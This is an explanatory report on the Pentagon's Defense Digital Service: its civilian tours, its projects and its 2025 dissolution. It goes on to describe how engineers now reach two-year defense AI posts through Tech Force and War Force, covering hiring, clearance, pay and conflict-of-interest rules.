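# The Defense Digital Service and civilian technology tours at the Pentagon as routes into defense AI

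## What was the Defense Digital Service, and what became of it?

The Defense Digital Service (DDS) was a small Pentagon office that ran on civilian tours from 2015 to 2025. A civilian tour is a fixed-term civilian job in government, usually of up to two years, that someone takes expecting to return to other work. The DDS hired software engineers, designers and product managers from private companies to work on the US military's technical problems for a year or two, then replaced them. In 2022 the Department of Defense put the office under its new headquarters for artificial intelligence, and in the spring of 2025 nearly all its remaining staff resigned. A year later the department began recruiting engineers for two-year civilian posts again, in larger numbers and with AI as the stated purpose. The DDS is the closest precedent for those posts.

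### How a tour differs from other ways of working for the military

Chris Lynch, the first director of the DDS, used military terms for work there, calling it a "deployment" and a "tour of duty for nerds", according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members* (2018). But a civilian on a tour does not enlist, holds no rank and can resign like any other employee.

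A contractor works for a company that sells its services to the department, while someone on a tour works for the government itself. That person can therefore take part in decisions that federal rules reserve for officials, and is bound by federal ethics rules, including limits on some kinds of work after leaving. A permanent civil servant has the same employer and much the same obligations, but the job has no end date and usually offers promotion through a series of grades. Lynch stressed that his people were not there for the career. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Digital Service Delivers Mission-Aligned Tech for DOD*, his successor, Brett Goldstein, saw "some beauty" in hiring people who cared about the mission and knew from the start that their time was limited.

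### Why the Pentagon set up the office

The model came from the failure of HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, which broke down as soon as it opened in October 2013. While acting director of the DDS, Jinyoung Englund wrote in a recruiting essay, *The rebels won*, that the site processed six of its 250,000 applicants in the first 24 hours. The Obama administration responded in August 2014 by creating the US Digital Service (USDS), a White House team of technologists from private companies.

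Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, announced a Pentagon version on 18 November 2015. He had complained earlier that year that the department's bureaucracy was too slow to fund promising ideas. The new team would bring in technologists "for a specific period of time, or for a specific project", so limited tours were part of the design from the start. Defense One's *Meet the Head of the Pentagon’s Agile New Digital Team* reported that Lynch started the day of the announcement, having flown in from the West Coast the day before. He had founded several companies, managed software development at Microsoft, and worked at the USDS on benefits for service members.

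### Short terms and a direct line

Civilians joined on two-year terms that the office could extend by another two, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024), the fullest outside account of how the office ran. They worked alongside serving military personnel, who made up 19 of the roughly 70 staff in May 2019. Lynch looked for engineers who had already built and shipped products, which he said was less common than it sounds. Goldstein later added people who understood contracting, legal review and the front office, whom he and his deputy called "bureaucracy hackers."

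Work usually began with a request from the Secretary's office or from a part of the military. A team of four to six people might study a problem for up to a month and then write up its advice. A full project took six months to a year and tended to end in a prototype, which the requesting organization then had to fund and maintain. Someone serving a two-year term could fit in perhaps two or three full projects.

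The auditors found that newcomers knew little about earlier projects, or even about those still running, because people left every two years and the office kept poor records. Goldstein told FedScoop, in *DDS 2.0*, that when he took over in 2019, the office's partners complained that the team would come for a very short time, tell them what they were doing wrong, and leave them no wiser about how to do it better.

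What let so small a team get anything done was its place on the organisation chart. Its charter, the Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), had the Secretary choose the director, who reported straight to the offices of the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. As amended in 2019, it gave the team several practical powers:

- Other parts of the department had to open their information and computer systems to the team, within the limits of law and security rules.
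- The director could ask for a waiver of any department policy that stood in the way of a project, and whoever owned that policy had four business days to answer.
- Anyone who refused had to write down the reason and send it to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, who made the final decision.

An official elsewhere in the Pentagon therefore could not stop a project by delaying paperwork. Goldstein called the direct line a big advantage because it let the team respond quickly when something broke, according to *'SWAT team of nerds' tackles tough tech challenges* (Vergun, 2020).

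The same arrangement left the team dependent on whoever was Secretary. Its leverage over an organisation of nearly three million people came from the Secretary's authority and lasted only as long as the Secretary chose to use it. The team also relied on the Secretary's office for supervision and received little. The auditors found that between 2017 and 2020 two former directors had signed their own waivers instead of asking the owners of the policies. The team relied on these waivers to store and send controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, on cloud services that the department had not authorised for it. The office's lawyer explained that the first director had issued one such waiver and the next had followed the precedent. The auditors traced the problem to the Secretary's office, which had granted the authority without setting up any controls over its use.

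### Five directors and a shrinking staff

Lynch left within about a year of the department's chief information officer taking over the office's largest project, the JEDI cloud contract. He founded Rebellion Defense, and many of the early staff followed him there. The DDS separated from the USDS around the same time and had to take over recruiting, which the USDS had usually led. Goldstein and his deputy, Katie Olson, screened every candidate themselves and brought in more than 60 people.

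The Defense Digital Service had about 70 staff in May 2019 and 82 in October 2020. Goldstein told FedScoop that he and Olson had doubled the organisation, which suggests that it had shrunk to around 40 in between. One round of departures may therefore have taken close to half of the staff. An office staffed by people on short terms is more exposed to such losses than an ordinary government department. Goldstein did not want the team to grow much beyond 80.

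He left in 2021. Englund became acting director at the start of 2023 and handed over that August to Jennifer Hay, the fifth director in under eight years. Hay had spent nearly 20 years in the department and had recently worked in the private sector, according to Englund in *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*. Englund also estimated that about a third of the people who had passed through the DDS had gone on to leadership roles in government, a category the essay extended to universities and military suppliers. Englund's next job was in another part of the department's AI office, so for some people the tour led to a longer stay. By April 2025 the DDS had 14 staff.

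### Under the AI office

On 8 December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer. Its office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), opened on 1 February 2022. It combined the DDS with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had led the Pentagon's AI projects since 2018, and with two offices that handled data and analytics. A senior official told reporters that these bodies had each been working "as if the others don't exist", which caused gaps and duplication. The DDS's leaders had reason to be wary of the merger, because Federal News Network (2021) noted that they tended to see their direct reporting line as a large part of what made them fast.

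Hicks's memo, attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), made the new officer (the CDAO) an "intervening supervisor" between the DDS and the Secretary. The CDAO also took over the powers of the offices it absorbed, including the right to request waivers and the use of Schedule A(r), which allows hiring without the ranking procedures of ordinary federal recruitment.

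Englund presented the merger as a victory. *The rebels won* takes its title from a remark by Craig Martell, then the Chief Digital and AI Officer, and compares the move to a start-up's "Series A", its first large round of investment: "Same awesome team, newish name, much larger mission." The essay argues that the old DDS could fix a system but had little power over the rules that had made it bad, whereas the CDAO could rewrite policy, change how the department bought technology and recruit on a larger scale. Those powers would have addressed the complaint Goldstein heard in 2019. But Englund was the acting director and the essay was meant to attract recruits, and official documents from the next two years suggest that the merger was not a victory.

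The extra layer of supervision did not quickly stop the DDS from breaking the department's security policies. It was still using software and cloud services that violated them when the Inspector General's report came out in May 2024, more than two years after the merger. On 18 November 2024, exactly nine years after Carter's speech, the department cancelled the DDS's charter. The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), gives the DDS no role by name, but requires the CDAO to keep a "cadre of commercially experienced digital services experts". On paper, this turned the general repair team into a pool of staff for the AI office. The director of the DDS had selected projects in coordination with the Secretary, but under the new charter the CDAO chose the priorities and lent out its experts, when it had some available, for digital services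 that "enable data, analytics, and AI solutions".

A memo and a directive were enough to do this because the direct line was itself based on a directive. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had better protection because Congress required in its defence act for fiscal 2024 that the unit's director report directly to the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). But the department has since placed that unit "operationally" under its chief technology officer, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*.

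### The resignations of April 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative under Elon Musk, began in January 2025 by taking over the USDS and its name. Michigan Public (2025) reported that 21 of the former USDS staff resigned together on 25 February, writing that they would not use their skills to put Americans' data at risk.

The DDS followed in April. Politico broke the story after interviewing Hay and three of her colleagues, and The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* relayed its report. Hay and 11 others took deferred resignation, a government-wide offer that keeps employees on the payroll for some months after they agree to leave. SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025) reported that the remaining two were also leaving and that The Hill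 had confirmed the departures. Hay planned to leave by 1 May.

Hay said the team expected to be useful to DOGE. Musk's people wanted to automate work and bring in AI at the Pentagon, and the DDS had engineers who knew both the technology and the Pentagon. "We thought we were going to be called in," she told Politico. DOGE never called, and she described the team's remaining choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly". Every employee Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if not for DOGE.

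These accounts come from people who were leaving, but nothing the Pentagon said in reply contradicted them. They explain why the last 14 left, but not why the staff had already shrunk from 82 in 2020. Some of the others may have left in DOGE's first weeks, and some may have moved to other parts of the CDAO, as Englund did. But the Defense Digital Service lost its charter two months before DOGE existed.

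A Pentagon spokesperson told Politico that the CDAO would absorb the office's functions, but one departing member of the team expected work on countering enemy drones and recruiting technologists to stop. The CDAO was badly placed to take on more because it was also losing staff that spring. A defence official confirmed to DefenseScoop that it was still processing resignation requests. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, so that it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion", though supporters argued that it would bring AI research closer to use in the field.

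### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The new name follows an executive order of September 2026 in which President Trump told all federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. (The parent department has a new name too: since September 2025 the administration has called it the Department of War, although its legal name stays the same unless Congress changes it.)

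Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has not built such a system and that the name does not mark a technical milestone. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The order also does not change existing rules on AI, because changing them would take legislation.

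The office has a new logo and a new web address, and its site now names fewer of its officials. Its programmes, partnerships and open calls to industry continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The programmes include the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. The order covers job titles, so advertisements for engineering posts there will probably use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI".

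## What did its engineers work on, and what came of it?

The DDS mostly worked on general software and security, and did very little AI work. Its best-documented success was a contest for hackers, and its largest project was a cloud contract that the Pentagon later cancelled. Its engineers also built visa software, drone detectors, a Covid symptom tracker and a website for military families moving house. Almost all the figures for these projects come from the DDS or its parent department, except for the cloud contract, which the department's inspector general investigated.

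### Hack the Pentagon

In a bug bounty, an organisation names the systems that outsiders may attack, gives them legal permission to try, and pays for each real security flaw that nobody has reported before. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter already ran bug bounties in 2016, but no federal agency did. Someone who found a flaw in a Pentagon website risked prosecution for reporting it.

In January 2016 the DDS won approval for a trial bug bounty, which it opened on 18 April. The trial covered five of the department's largest public websites, according to Federal News Network. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, arranged background checks, sorted the reports and paid the hackers. Using a company also reassured hackers who suspected the Pentagon of building a database of them, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.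 The DDS worked with the department's lawyers on legal questions, such as whether government employees could collect bounties, and a team stood by to fix flaws as the reports arrived.

By the time the trial closed on 12 May, 1,410 people had registered and 252 of them had reported at least one flaw, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*. Many of their 1,189 reports were duplicates, but 138 described real flaws that the department's earlier security tests had missed. The department fixed them all by mid-June. The trial cost $150,000, or just under $1,100 per flaw. About half the money went to the hackers, in payments ranging from $100 to $15,000.

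The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit. This is the least reliable of the figures, because the department produced it and the U.S. Digital Service gives no basis for it. Englund later described the "potential impact" of the 138 flaws as over $1 million, the same sum. The count of 138 also doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

In June 2016 Ash Carter announced a permanent programme and asked the DDS to run more contests, write a policy protecting people who report flaws, and draft guidance so that other offices could buy the same service. Hack the Marine Corps followed in 2018, and by 2019 the programme had led to thousands of reports, according to the Department of Defense. Katie Savage, then the director, told her staff in *cheers to you and 2022* (2022) that the Hack the U.S. contest had brought in 349 actionable reports.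 Another contest, Hack the Microgrid, tested local power systems that the Army planned to install at 134 bases.

The programme ran for at least six years, through several changes of staff. It was easier to keep going than most DDS projects because each new round needed a contract and someone to fix the flaws, but not the engineers who had run the first round.

### Afghanistan, Ukraine and drones

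The DDS first worked on Afghanistan in November 2016, when it began replacing the software that NATO advisers used to record their dealings with Afghan officials. The old system worked so badly that advisers used it less and less and could not pass on what they knew to their successors, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Providing NATO advisors mission-critical information*. The need for the software ended with the advisory mission in 2021.

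During the withdrawal that year, Afghans who had worked for the United States needed proof of employment for their visa applications. The State Department asked the DDS to quickly identify two decades' worth of these workers. Katie Olson, then acting director, described the team's approach in FedScoop's *From Afghanistan to Ukraine, Pentagon applies tech-centered takeaways amid modern crises*. The team decided that the contractors who had employed the applicants could say for certain whether they had worked for the Americans, so it built a portal that automatically contacted the employer whenever someone applied.

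Savage wrote at the end of 2022 that these checks had led to visas for thousands of Afghans, and that the DDS would continue with a "sustainable program" for the backlog. More than a year after the withdrawal, the DDS was still doing the work, and a permanent arrangement was only planned. The portal handled visas, not the airlift. Commanders used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, to help run the evacuation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*.

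In 2022 the US European Command asked the DDS to help Ukraine coordinate aid from its allies. DDS staff spent months at a headquarters in Europe with a British counterpart team, working on ways for NATO and non-NATO countries to share information. Politico, as quoted by Townhall, described the result as databases for transferring military and humanitarian aid. It is unclear how well they worked. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found that the Pentagon lacked good data for tracking its own deliveries to Ukraine, and that its guidance did not clearly define when to record an item as delivered. That finding covers the whole department, so it doesn't show whether the DDS's databases worked, but it does show that they had not solved the wider problem.

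The office's work on drone detection lasted longer than most of its crisis work. In 2020 Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, had the DDS take over Rogue Squadron, a counter-drone unit, from the Defense Innovation Unit, according to the Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *Katie Savage*. DDS engineers fielded low-cost equipment for detecting and tracking small drones. They helped protect two hospital ships during the pandemic, as Vergun reported, and in 2022 they installed detectors at military commands to learn what normal drone traffic looked like there.

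In May 2024 the Defense Digital Service (DDS) held a week-long hackathon with the Army and US Central Command on defending bases against one-way attack drones. DDS reported that many of the resulting recommendations were going into existing military systems. It published no figures on how many drones its equipment detected or how many units used the equipment. One of the staff who resigned in 2025 expected the counter-drone work to stop, but the DDS page on the AI office's website still lists the work as current.

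### Everyday software

Much of the rest was ordinary software for soldiers, veterans and their families. The biggest by number of users may have been the Covid symptom tracker. The DDS began it in 2020 for the crew of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, and Goldstein told FedScoop that the team was delivering within 24 hours of the first phone call. More than 200,000 personnel eventually used the app, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Katie Savage*. Three other projects have published figures:

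| Project | Problem | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Software flaws caused the denial of about 5% of veterans' health care requests | The team processed 20,000 documents and cut transfer times from three months to one day | Department of Defense |
| Move.mil | Families struggled to organise moves between bases | The DDS expected savings of over 3,000 weeks of lost work a year | Defense Digital Service |
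| AmmoOp | Ordering ammunition for training took the 82nd Airborne Division too long | Early tests pointed to savings of over 8,900 soldier-hours a year | Defense Digital Service |

The savings for Move.mil and AmmoOp are forecasts. The department made Move.mil part of Military OneSource, its support service for military families, so the site has a clear new owner. Such handovers were a weak point in the early years. Goldstein told FedScoop that when he arrived in 2019 he found plenty of good ideas, but not the commitment to stay with a project once it became "kind of boring but still critical".

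### How much of it was AI?

The DDS's final project list, which dates from May 2025, names 11 projects, and only two of them are mainly AI. Both use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT:

- Axon was a set of tools for adapting language models to the department's own material. The DDS used it to train a model to answer questions about Pentagon policies, and reported that this was the first language model on one of the department's supercomputing centres.
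- Combee let people operate machines, such as a small four-wheeled robot, by giving instructions in plain language.

The DDS described Combee as part of its "experimenting" and published no user figures for either project. Axon no longer appears on the AI office's version of the list. A third project, Bastion, was a pilot for matching tanker aircraft with planes that need fuel. It used constraint optimisation, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, which is closer to traditional logistics software than to modern AI.

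The office also helped to make teaching materials for a public test of AI models at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in August 2023. AI Village, a group that meets at the conference, invited hackers to look for faults in models from Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability. Englund reported that the DDS helped to build a beginners' web app, "Hacking LLM's 101", and a workshop with a miniature rover, "Chatbot Take the Wheel".

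Little of the DDS's output was AI. The exact share is unknown because the list counts projects rather than hours of work and leaves out the technical advice that the office kept private. Vergun also mentioned in 2020 that the DDS was working with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but gave no details. The Pentagon had this separate centre for AI, which helps explain why the DDS did so little AI work itself. An engineer who joined the DDS hoping to work on AI would probably have spent most of the tour on something else.

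### The JEDI cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was meant to supply the whole department with cloud computing, meaning storage and processing power rented over the internet. By May 2018, parts of the Pentagon had more than 500 separate cloud projects, each with its own purchasing and security. Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had already told the DDS in September 2017 to find one modern service that could hold everything from unclassified to top secret information. The fullest account of what followed is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020).

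The DDS led the first phase. Its staff put the same eight questions to a series of technology companies and consulted the CIA, which had bought its cloud from a single supplier. The CIA reasoned that its staff did not know enough about cloud computing to secure several systems at once, and that orders would go through faster without a new competition each time. A DDS employee then wrote the business case for JEDI, which recommended a single contractor. The contract would be worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

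The recommendation to make a single award caused most of the trouble. Two members of Congress objected that it went against normal industry practice and worried that some of the requirements favoured one company. Competitors said that company was Amazon. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, recalled a "huge amount of debate" and was still undecided in January 2018, but she approved the single award that July.

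By then the DDS was no longer in charge of the purchase, which Shanahan had given to a new programme office in January 2018 and to the department's chief information officer in June. The DDS kept some influence, since its lawyer became the head of the programme office that October. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a court froze the work in February 2020. The department cancelled JEDI, which was designed for a single supplier, in July 2021 and later divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

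The inspector general found the decision to use one supplier lawful and the requirements reasonable. The investigators did not judge whether Microsoft deserved to win. They also could not fully examine whether the White House had interfered, because the department's lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about it.

#### The Amazon allegation

Deap Ubhi, a product manager at the DDS, had worked for Amazon's cloud business until January 2016. He joined the Pentagon's JEDI cloud team on 13 September 2017 and reopened talks about a job at Amazon nine days later. On 3 October he told his former Amazon manager that he was committed to returning. He kept working on JEDI, and on 18 October he sat in on the DDS's meeting with Amazon about Amazon's cloud services. He accepted Amazon's job offer on 27 October.

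A few days later Ubhi withdrew from JEDI, and the DDS cut off his access to the project's files the same day. He told the DDS's lawyer and a Pentagon ethics lawyer that he was withdrawing because Amazon might buy his start-up, Tablehero, but Amazon had turned Tablehero down in December 2016. The department learned the real reason only in February 2019, when Amazon saw his explanation in court papers and wrote to correct it.

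The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that Ubhi had lied three times. He lied to the two lawyers, and he falsely told Amazon that Pentagon ethics officials had cleared him. He had also failed to disclose the job talks. The investigators found that this broke federal purchasing rules and the department's ethics rules, and they believed the false statements were also a crime. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges and gave no reason.

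The inspector general found that Ubhi's work on the purchase was "not substantial" and gave Amazon no advantage. Part of the evidence came from DDS colleagues, who said they had rewritten his drafts because the drafts were not good. They had an interest in playing down his role, but the timing supports their account. When he withdrew, the department had no formal request for bids, acquisition strategy or finished business case. People far senior to him made the main decisions later, and Amazon did not win the contract.

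It is harder to establish what he might have told Amazon, because he had also attended meetings where Microsoft and Google described their services. He denied passing anything on, and the investigators found no evidence that he had. But he declined to be interviewed, so they could not question him under oath.

The DDS's lawyer had briefed Ubhi on conflicts of interest when he joined, and in June 2017 the office required every employee to go through their investments with her. These safeguards relied on people telling the truth about their plans, which is a particular weakness in an office that recruits from technology companies and expects its staff to go back to them, since some of those companies will want to sell to the Pentagon.

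### Where the staff went next

Lynch and many of the early staff left for Rebellion Defense, which develops AI software for the military, so people from an office that did little AI work went on to sell AI to the government. Others stayed in public service, including Savage, whom Maryland chose to run its information technology department.

These careers are on record because the people were directors or joined a director's company, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary engineers did after a tour. Englund's estimate of a third in leadership roles is the closest to a measurement, but he gave no headcount or definition of leadership and did not say what the other two thirds did. There appears to be no independent study of how many returned to industry, stayed in government or went to work on AI.

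## How does an engineer get a two-year civilian post at the Pentagon now?

Engineers now get civilian tours at the Pentagon mainly through Tech Force, a government-wide hiring programme led by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency. An engineer applies through a shared advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, and takes OPM's tests. A Pentagon office then chooses from those who pass, and a background investigation follows. The pay is far higher than the government usually offers early-career staff, but the wait between application and first day can exceed six months.

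### Tech Force and War Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced Tech Force in December 2025. OPM sought about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms that could start as soon as March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). It named 29 companies as partners, including Anduril, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The partners can train recruits, nominate their own staff and consider recruits for jobs after their terms end.

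On 30 June 2026 OPM and the Department of War launched War Force, a Tech Force drive to recruit for the Pentagon. War Force would hire hundreds of engineers on top of Tech Force's 1,000, according to a defence official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. The official said the CDAO, now the SIO, was using the drive "extensively".

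The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures cited in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026). Some of this was deliberate, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called in March 2025 for fewer civilian posts and more automation. The department lost about 27,000 technical employees between October 2024 and the end of 2025. OPM defines "technical" broadly, but about 7,600 of those who left reportedly worked in IT. A few hundred engineers on two-year terms would replace only a small part of the technical staff who left.

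### From advertisement to offer

The War Force advertisement sought "forward deployed engineers", a term for engineers who work alongside the people who use their software. It closed on 17 July. Applicants had to be US citizens or nationals but did not need a degree. USAJOBS set out the process:

1. The applicant submits a questionnaire and a résumé of no more than two pages. Reviewers do not read cover letters.
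2. The applicant takes USA Hire, an online test of general skills such as reasoning and teamwork. It takes about two hours.
3. An outside contractor gives the applicant a 90-minute coding test, which the applicant cannot pause.
4. Those who pass both tests go through a résumé review and an interview.
5. Successful candidates join a list that agencies can use for up to a year.
6. Agencies interview people from the list, check references and make tentative offers.

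Applicants have limited control over where they end up. Other federal agencies could hire from the same advertisement, and a candidate who turns down a tentative offer from any of them may drop out of consideration altogether. Someone who applied only to work on AI at the Pentagon might therefore have to choose between accepting an unwanted job elsewhere and risking no offer.

Passing the tests does not guarantee an offer either. In a June memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, OPM director Kupor (2026) told agencies that 911 Tech Force candidates were ready to hire, including 431 software engineers. He urged agencies to use these candidate lists before advertising similar jobs themselves, and named a shortage of interviewers and unconfirmed funding among the usual causes of delay. Agencies must pay for their own Tech Force staff.

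The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which ended in 2025, worked similarly. OPM chose the finalists, and agencies decided whether to hire them. On average, half of the finalists over the last ten years did not get a federal job, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which may have discouraged some agencies from hiring.

### Appointment, clearance and start date

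Tech Force appointments use Schedule A(r), part of the "excepted service", the federal jobs outside the ordinary competitive system. These appointments skip the step of ranking applicants, so an agency can in theory hire someone much faster than the roughly 100 days that ordinary hiring takes.

OPM's tests and interviews take up some of the time saved. Veterans also go ahead of other candidates on the otherwise unranked list. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in August 2026 that this preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

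Schedule A(r) does not speed up the security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. LawAI estimates that an average new employee waits two to six months or more, depending on the level of clearance and on complications such as foreign business ties.

An interim clearance can shorten the wait. If an initial review raises no concerns, the agency can let the person start work while the full investigation continues. LawAI found that agencies use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the chance of a refusal later. Some political appointees have received clearances within days, so the wait depends partly on how much an agency's leaders care about a case. An applicant can ask the hiring office whether it requests interim clearances, but the government decides.

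### When the term ends

The appointment lasts two years, and the agency can extend it to a maximum of four. After that, the engineer has no right to another federal job and has to apply for one to stay in government. Engineers who want to leave can approach the partner companies, which have promised unspecified "paths" into private work.

LawAI proposed that the White House give people who complete a term "non-competitive eligibility", which would let them move into permanent posts without competing against the public. The White House already does this for former Peace Corps volunteers. Without it, a person who did well at the Pentagon might still have to go through the 100-day process to stay.

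### Two advertised jobs

These posts can differ a lot, as two advertisements show. One was for a forward deployed engineer, the main War Force job. The other, for a *Mission Engineer* on USAJOBS, is still open.

| | Forward deployed engineer | Mission Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Building and integrating software, including AI | Simulating weapons and military missions |
| Annual pay | $125,776 to nearly $200,000, depending partly on location | $143,913 to $187,093 |
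| Grade | GS-14 | NH-4, equivalent to GS-14 |
| Clearance | Secret or top secret | TS/SCI |
| Term | Two years, extendable to four | Two years, extendable to four |
| Location | Mostly Washington | Washington, with up to 25% travel |
| Closing date | 17 July 2026 | 22 December 2026 |

GS-14 is the second-highest of the 15 grades on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. TS/SCI means a top secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material under extra restrictions. The pay range for the forward deployed engineer combines Terrill's starting figure with the upper figure from DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort*.

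A Mission Engineer writes C++ code for AFSIM, a program that simulates combat between many systems at once. The work includes modelling missiles, aircraft and sensors, estimating whether a proposed weapon would survive and succeed, and advising senior leaders on which research to fund. The listed duties don't include AI work, and expertise in a field such as hypersonic flight or undersea warfare matters more than AI experience.

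The forward deployed engineer post is closer to AI, though perhaps less so than the publicity suggested. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* described engineers who would work with "frontier AI" and embed "down to the unit level". But the defence official told Breaking Defense that engineers would embed that way only in some cases, and Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026) reported that most of the posts would be in Washington.

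The advertisement's sample duties include connecting software systems, automating tests and reviewing other engineers' code. AI is not among the sample duties and appears only as one example of useful past experience. Duties also vary between agencies, so anyone who wants to work on AI should ask the hiring office about the actual project before accepting an offer.

### Promises and results

By late May 2026, Tech Force had made between 180 and 200 hires, but only 10 people had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. Kupor said he was "learning the government hiring process does take time" and blamed some of the delay on confusion among personnel officials about which of the usual rules applied.

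About 60 people had started by June, and Kupor put the number at "just about 500" on 17 November. This was half the original goal, eight months after the earliest date OPM had suggested for reaching it, but still a lot for such a programme. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the last class of the US Digital Corps, a programme for early-career technologists, had 70.

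These Tech Force figures cover the whole government. There appears to be no public count of War Force hires, so it is unclear how many of the 500 work at the Pentagon or whether the promised hundreds have arrived. War Force selections began only in August, and some of those selected may still be waiting for clearances.

More advertisements are likely. OPM told agencies in July to plan their technology hiring for fiscal 2027 and encouraged them to use War Force where it applied, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*.

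### An illustrative case

Suppose a software engineer named Anna, with two years of experience and no clearance, applied to War Force in July 2026. The timeline below combines the advertised schedule with LawAI's range for clearance times. The exact dates and the one-month wait for an interim clearance are assumptions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2026 | Anna applies |
| Mid-July | She takes the two online tests |
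| Early August | She has her first interview |
| Late August | A Pentagon office interviews her |
| 15 September | The office makes a tentative offer |
| 15 October | She starts, if she gets an interim clearance |
| 15 November to 15 March 2027 | She starts, if she has to wait for a full clearance |

Anna would wait a little over three months in the best case and more than eight in the worst. She should keep her current job after the tentative offer, because the background investigation comes later and could still end her application.

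Her pay depends heavily on the kind of federal job she takes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes a fictional data science graduate who has a private offer of $145,000, plus shares and a signing bonus. The Pentagon's entry-level data science post, at grade GS-7, pays her about $55,000. She hears nothing for more than five weeks after applying and takes the private job. If Anna had the same choices and a GS-14 term post in Washington, her basic pay would compare as follows:

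| Job | Annual pay | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | $145,000, plus shares and bonus | $290,000, plus shares and bonus |
| GS-14 term post | $143,913 | $287,826 |
| GS-7 entry-level permanent post | $55,000 | $110,000 |

The calculation leaves out raises, taxes and benefits. It uses the bottom of the Mission Engineer's pay range because that post is in Washington and has an equivalent grade. By this calculation, the term post nearly matches the private salary and pays more than two and a half times as much as the permanent one. However, the permanent post has no end date and may lead to promotion, while the Mission Engineer advertisement lists promotion potential as "none".

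The high grade could also cause friction. Someone familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its candidates lacked the experience GS-14 employees usually have, and that it was unclear how this would affect their colleagues' morale. OPM's own first Tech Force recruit had graduated from college only the year before.

### Keeping a stake in a technology company

Tech Force recruits are federal employees, so two conflict-of-interest laws apply to them. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars them from working on official matters in which they have a financial interest. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may have to stay out of decisions that could affect the company's value. Section 209 bars recruits from taking outside pay for their government work.

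These laws are hardest to apply to people on leave from a company. OPM planned to bring in more than 100 managers on unpaid leave from its partner companies, which would still employ them during their tours. Technology companies pay employees partly in restricted stock units, promised shares that "vest", or become the employee's, in instalments over several years. OPM asked the Justice Department whether shares that vest during a tour count as outside pay.

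Shares awarded before the tour can generally keep vesting during it without breaking the law, according to the Justice Department's opinion *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (3 March 2026). A payment breaks the law only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work. The department reasoned that these shares reward earlier work, provided that they would vest on the same schedule during other kinds of leave.

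The opinion has several limits:

- It assumes that the employee will stay out of any matter affecting the company.
- It covers shares awarded before the tour. New awards during the tour could break the law.
- It advises companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary share awards.
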